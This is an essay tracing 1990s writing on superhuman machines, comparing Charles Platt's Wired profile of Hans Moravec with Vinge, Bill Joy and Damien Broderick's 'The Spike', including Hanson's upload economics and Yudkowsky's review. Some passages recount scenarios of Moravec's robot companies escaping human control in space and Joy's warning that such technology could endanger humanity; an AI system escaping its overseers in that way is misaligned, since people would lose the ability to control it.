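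Platt's profile of Moravec does not seem to use the word "Extropian" or the word "singularity". Wired had already printed a feature on the Extropians and an interview with Vinge, so Platt was not hiding either from its readers. Moravec had been working on his ideas about superhuman machines since before the Extropians existed, and his argument did not need their philosophy or Vinge's term. But a reader who knew Moravec only from the profile would not have learned that a group in California treated him as a hero.

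### Beside Regis, Vinge and Joy

The journalist Ed Regis had introduced the Extropians to *Wired*'s readers a year earlier, in "Meet the Extropians" (1994), after attending the Institute's first conference. Hughes says in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the article greatly increased the group's visibility. Regis therefore did much more than Platt to make the movement known.

The interview with Vinge came out in June 1995, four months before the profile. Vinge told Wired that technology was close to being out of control, though most of the conversation was about living forever. He argued that a human mind does not have enough depth to fill ten thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live that long would have to keep growing. He compared a person to a thimble of indigo dye, which would turn the water in a bathtub blue and might still show in a swimming pool, but would be impossible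 to find in the Atlantic Ocean. Vinge was asking what would be left of a person who became superhuman. Unlike the interview, Platt's profile described how the machines would arrive and what they would do to people's jobs.

In April 2000 Wired ran a cover story called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reports that Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and challenged technologists to think about the morality of their work. Platt had described the same danger to Wired's readers more than four years earlier, but he presented it as one man's hope and raised the objections as questions. Joy made the danger his main argument, and he had the authority of someone who built computers for a living.

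Of the three pieces from the mid-1990s, Platt's gave readers the fullest account of how superhuman machines might come about and what might follow. In 1997, Wired's new book imprint, HardWired, also reissued *The Silicon Man*, his novel about what happens to a person inside somebody else's machine, six years after it first came out. According to Author Wars, a site that lists editions, the reissue was a 327-page paperback with a new copyright date but no sign of revision.

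## Does Broderick's "The Spike" draw on Platt?

Damien Broderick's *The Spike* probably does not draw on Platt, except at second hand. The book deals with cryonics, uploading and Moravec's robots, and Platt had written about all of these before Broderick began it. But Platt does not appear in the index, and Broderick's pages on the robots seem to follow Moravec's own paper, not Platt's article. Broderick took far more from the Extropians list, where he was an active member.

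Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian novelist, editor and critic with a doctorate in the semiotics of fiction and science, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*. In a 1999 radio interview, he said that decades of reading science fiction had probably made him more relaxed about such ideas than most people (interview by Koval, who reprinted it after his death in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*). In *The Spike* he was trying "to confront the reality of exponential change".

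### A graph that goes straight up

The title refers to a graph. In *The Headlong Rush of Time*, the first chapter of the 2001 edition, Broderick describes a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. After ten doublings it is about a thousand times its original size, and growing from 1,000 to 2,000 takes no longer than growing from one to two. He thought human progress followed a curve like this and would go "straight up some time after 2030 and before 2100".

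Such a curve keeps getting steeper but never goes straight up, and the place where it seems to bend depends on how someone draws the graph. A real spike needs each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, any number of doublings would fit into two years.

Broderick attributes the extra speed to AI. In *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), he reports a talk Vinge gave in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge asked what people would build five months after the first machine as intelligent as a human, or what the machine itself would build. Dan Clemmensen, a member of the Extropians list whom Broderick quotes at length, said the curve would then change from exponential to "hyper-exponential". The book's case therefore depends much more on machines improving themselves than on the trends it plots. If More was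 right that each gain in intelligence might take years, there would be no Spike even if progress were very fast.

The other technologies matter because Broderick thought that building very advanced AI might require either nanotechnology, which he called "minting" after the initials of molecular nanotechnology, or a command of biology from DNA upwards. Uploading might require both AI and nanotechnology, the latter to scan a brain synapse by synapse. He gave about forty consecutive pages of the 1997 edition to uploading, though he doubted that an uploaded copy of him would be him.

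He knew that trends can mislead. He scored ideas for "bogosity", from zero for evolution and quantum theory to ten for a flat Earth, and gave the idea that we are heading towards the Singularity a provisional five, the same as parapsychology. As evidence that computers were still speeding up, he cited the growth of the largest known prime number, from 378,632 digits in September 1996 to more than two million by June 1999. But he noted that the later records came from a project that pooled volunteers' computers over the Internet. Much of the growth may have come from using more machines, so it is poor evidence of how fast each machine was improving.

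Broderick was more cautious about dates than some of the people he quoted. Clemmensen thought that people and the Internet together might reach critical mass around 2006 and start rewriting themselves within weeks. Broderick follows this with Drexler's warning that nanotechnology would attract "flaky thinkers". But he found the US Air Force timid. In 1996 it had consulted about two thousand people to imagine six versions of the year 2025, and even the most futuristic one included no truly discontinuous technology. The Air Force was right to leave such technology out of 2025, though Broderick's own predicted range of dates doesn't start until 2030.

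### Two editions

On 1 December 1996 Broderick told the list that he was about halfway through a book on the Singularity. He was calling it *The Spike* because he thought the word was shorter than Vinge's term and easier for people who weren't physicists or mathematicians. He and his publisher hoped for a "*huge*" audience. He later said he had written the original in 1996, but he must have finished it in 1997. Members of the list were reading the Australian edition by August of that year.

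The American edition came out in 2001. That January Broderick told John Clark, another list member, that he had made the opening easier for general readers and updated as many of the technical examples as he could. The largest change was a long closing chapter that summarised various thinkers' views of how and when a singularity would happen, ending with Yudkowsky's.

Broderick openly acknowledged his main source, Vinge. In a 2001 magazine review that reached the list as *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, the novelist Norman Spinrad wrote that the central idea came from Vinge "with generous acknowledgment". Spinrad also credited Vinge with the name "the Spike", which Broderick had coined himself.

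### Looking for Platt

In August 1997 Broderick posted the book's whole index to the list, under the heading *SPIKE: The Index!*, so that members could see whether he had mentioned them. It has no entry for Platt or *The Silicon Man*. Wired is listed only for page 72. Its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, is also listed for that page, so Broderick was probably referring to him. By contrast, Moravec has nine consecutive pages and Hanson has eight, while Vinge and Drexler appear throughout the book.

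The omission is some evidence that Broderick didn't draw on Platt, because his index includes many people who appear on just one page, among them the novelists William Gibson and Greg Egan. He could have used Platt in two obvious places, the pages on uploading and the earlier ones on cryonics, where he discusses Robert Ettinger.

Broderick warned that the index left out the footnotes, so Platt could be in one of those. The notes presumably fill only the eleven pages from 258 to 268, because the index has entries for pages 256 and 257 and for pages 269 to 272, but none for the pages in between. Page 257 looks like the acknowledgements, because about twenty people have entries for it, including Moravec, Drexler, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Eugene Leitl. Platt is not among them. He does not appear in the long excerpt from the 2001 edition either.

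Broderick and Platt had acquaintances in common. The index of "The Spike" lists one page for Gregory Benford, the friend who introduced Platt to cryonics, and three for the cryonicist Paul Wakfer. Neither entry is evidence that Broderick read Platt, since any science fiction writer might cite Benford, and Broderick could have learned Wakfer's views from Wakfer himself.

Platt did influence the book in one indirect way. His remark about thirty years of promises led Vinge to give specific years in the 1993 essay, which Broderick cites for Vinge's expectation of a singularity by perhaps 2025 or 2030. The estimate was Vinge's own, but without Platt he might have left the date vague.

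### Whose robots?

The strongest reason to suspect that Broderick drew on Platt is that both describe Moravec's machines escaping human control in space. Platt's article, *Superhumanism*, came out in October 1995, about a year before Broderick was halfway through his book. In the article, a company goes bankrupt on Earth and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

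Broderick could have read this in Wired or in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec's earlier paper in the Extropians' conference proceedings. Any details in Broderick's version that appear in only one of the two would indicate which he used.

The best clue is the entry for "Exes" in Broderick's index (pages 238 to 241, 246 and 247), a term that Moravec coined in his paper and that Platt's article never uses. It covers both ex-companies, such as Platt's orphaned research division, and ex-humans, who do not appear in Platt's article. An ex-human is a person who wants to become a robot or grow beyond set biological limits. Moravec thought such people too dangerous to keep on Earth, so they would give up their legal standing as humans, their income, their vote and their right to live here. In exchange, they would get complete freedom and enough money for a homestead in space.

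Other entries also support this. Just before the Exes, Broderick has "Pension funds" on page 236 and "Company law" and "Tribalism" on page 237. Moravec covers all three in his paper. He suggests supporting everyone through an expanded pension system, describes how corporate law would bind robot companies, and predicts that people with no need to work would go back to living in tribes. Platt mentions a tax to support everyone and laws for the companies, but not pension funds or a return to tribal life.

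Page 240, in the middle of the pages on the Exes, also has an entry for "Iterated Tit-for-Tat", a strategy for repeated dealings in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It fits an argument in Moravec's paper that Exes would have good reason to be honest. A human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others, and one that cheated would struggle to find partners. Platt instead explains peace among the machines by saying that fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the pieces.

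This doesn't prove that Broderick had not seen *Superhumanism*, since he might have read it and still preferred to use Moravec directly. But everything the index shows him using was available from Moravec, and some of it was not in Platt. Broderick also followed Moravec's work closely. In *Oz & extropian fiction*, a November 1997 post, he told a newcomer that Moravec was an "excellent place" to start. He also knew the working title and publisher of Moravec's next book, which had no publisher yet when Platt wrote his article.

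### What the list gave him

Broderick's use of the list is easy to document because he named the people he quoted. He used Clemmensen's forecast in both editions. He also retold a long argument between Clark, whom he called Pelagius, and Lyle Burkhead, whom he called Augustine. Judging by the index, much of the argument was about whether nanotechnology would bring AI "genies" that could make anything on request. In 2001 he thanked Clark for his help, though he thought Clark had "some scary ideas about uploading".

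Hanson's economics of copied minds is the best example of what Broderick got from such people. Broderick devoted pages 175 to 182 of the 1997 book to Hanson, and returned to the argument in *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004), a chapter in an academic collection. Hanson argues that once a mind is a program, copying a worker costs almost nothing, and ordinary economics then leads to an unpleasant result.

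Suppose an uploaded accountant earns $100 a day and the computer time to run the program costs $10. Each new copy makes a profit of $90 a day, so somebody will make more copies. As accountants multiply, their pay falls until it is close to $10 and another copy would make almost no profit. Hanson concludes that "the typical copy would have an income near 'subsistence' level". Even if most people refused to be copied, it would make little difference, because copies of a few willing workers could fill every job.

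Hanson says that people who limit how often they copy themselves could turn a nest egg into a fortune and leave a few descendants very rich. They would live on what they own, since their labour would be worth almost nothing. This works only if the law protects their savings and stops others from copying them without permission. Broderick's index has entries for both "Illicit copying" and "Pirate upload copies".

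Hanson's calculation treats uploads as separate people who stay roughly as they were, and Broderick thought this assumed too much continuity. A person made of code might rewrite parts of it or link up with other uploads and with AIs, which looked to Broderick like "a recipe for a Spike". He was right that it would be hard to say how many workers there were, or who was earning the wage. But there would still be competition. A merged mind has to pay for its computer time, and if it does the work more cheaply than separate minds, it will push their wages down further.

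### "Wrong, of course"

Yudkowsky posted one of the first reviews, *Review of "The Spike"* (Yudkowsky, 1997), to the list on 12 August 1997. He called *The Spike* "a fine book" and "Wrong, of course", adding that nobody could hope for better when discussing the future. He liked the description of the Exes, which he credited to Moravec, and Broderick's distinctions between ideas of what a singularity would be. He also told members to look for blunt comments about them in a footnote on page 261 that the index did not cover.

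Yudkowsky complained about how the book treated his own ideas. Broderick had given him about six pages and was horrified by his suggestion of tinkering with children's brains to make them more intelligent. Yudkowsky spent "a frantic day" writing an essay on the ethics of the idea. He felt that Broderick had quoted his dramatic conclusions without the technical reasoning behind them, though he accepted that nobody could fit forty pages into six. The complaint is partly fair, but more neuroscience would not have removed the reason for horror, which is that a child cannot consent to such an experiment.

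Yudkowsky was also irritated when Broderick sounded like Ed Regis, who had made fun of the Extropians' hubris. Yudkowsky could believe that Broderick was occasionally horrified, but not that he was shocked after so long on the list. He may have been right, but the book was for people who had never seen the list, and a guide who admits that the ideas sound mad is more useful to them than one who no longer notices.

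He also found the politics slanted. He thought Broderick favoured a middle road between socialism and capitalism and had quoted him in a way that made him look "a little socialist". The index does show a strong interest in a guaranteed income, which it lists on most pages from 198 to 207. But Moravec's robots would leave people without wages, so if Broderick took the robots seriously, he had to explain what people would live on.

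Yudkowsky's most serious objection was to describing life after the Singularity at all. He thought that nobody could get it right and that people should work out how to reach the Singularity instead. Broderick invited this objection by describing the Singularity as the place where the future starts to go "completely opaque" and then spending many pages on what lies beyond it.

Still, some arguments about that future don't depend on understanding a superhuman mind. Hanson's assumes only that copying is cheap and that computer time costs money, and Moravec's account of the Exes relies on competition for space and energy. Either could be wrong, but people can check the reasoning before any such machine exists. Such arguments also have a practical use, because Yudkowsky wanted to choose a route to the Singularity, which is hard to do without some idea of where each route leads.
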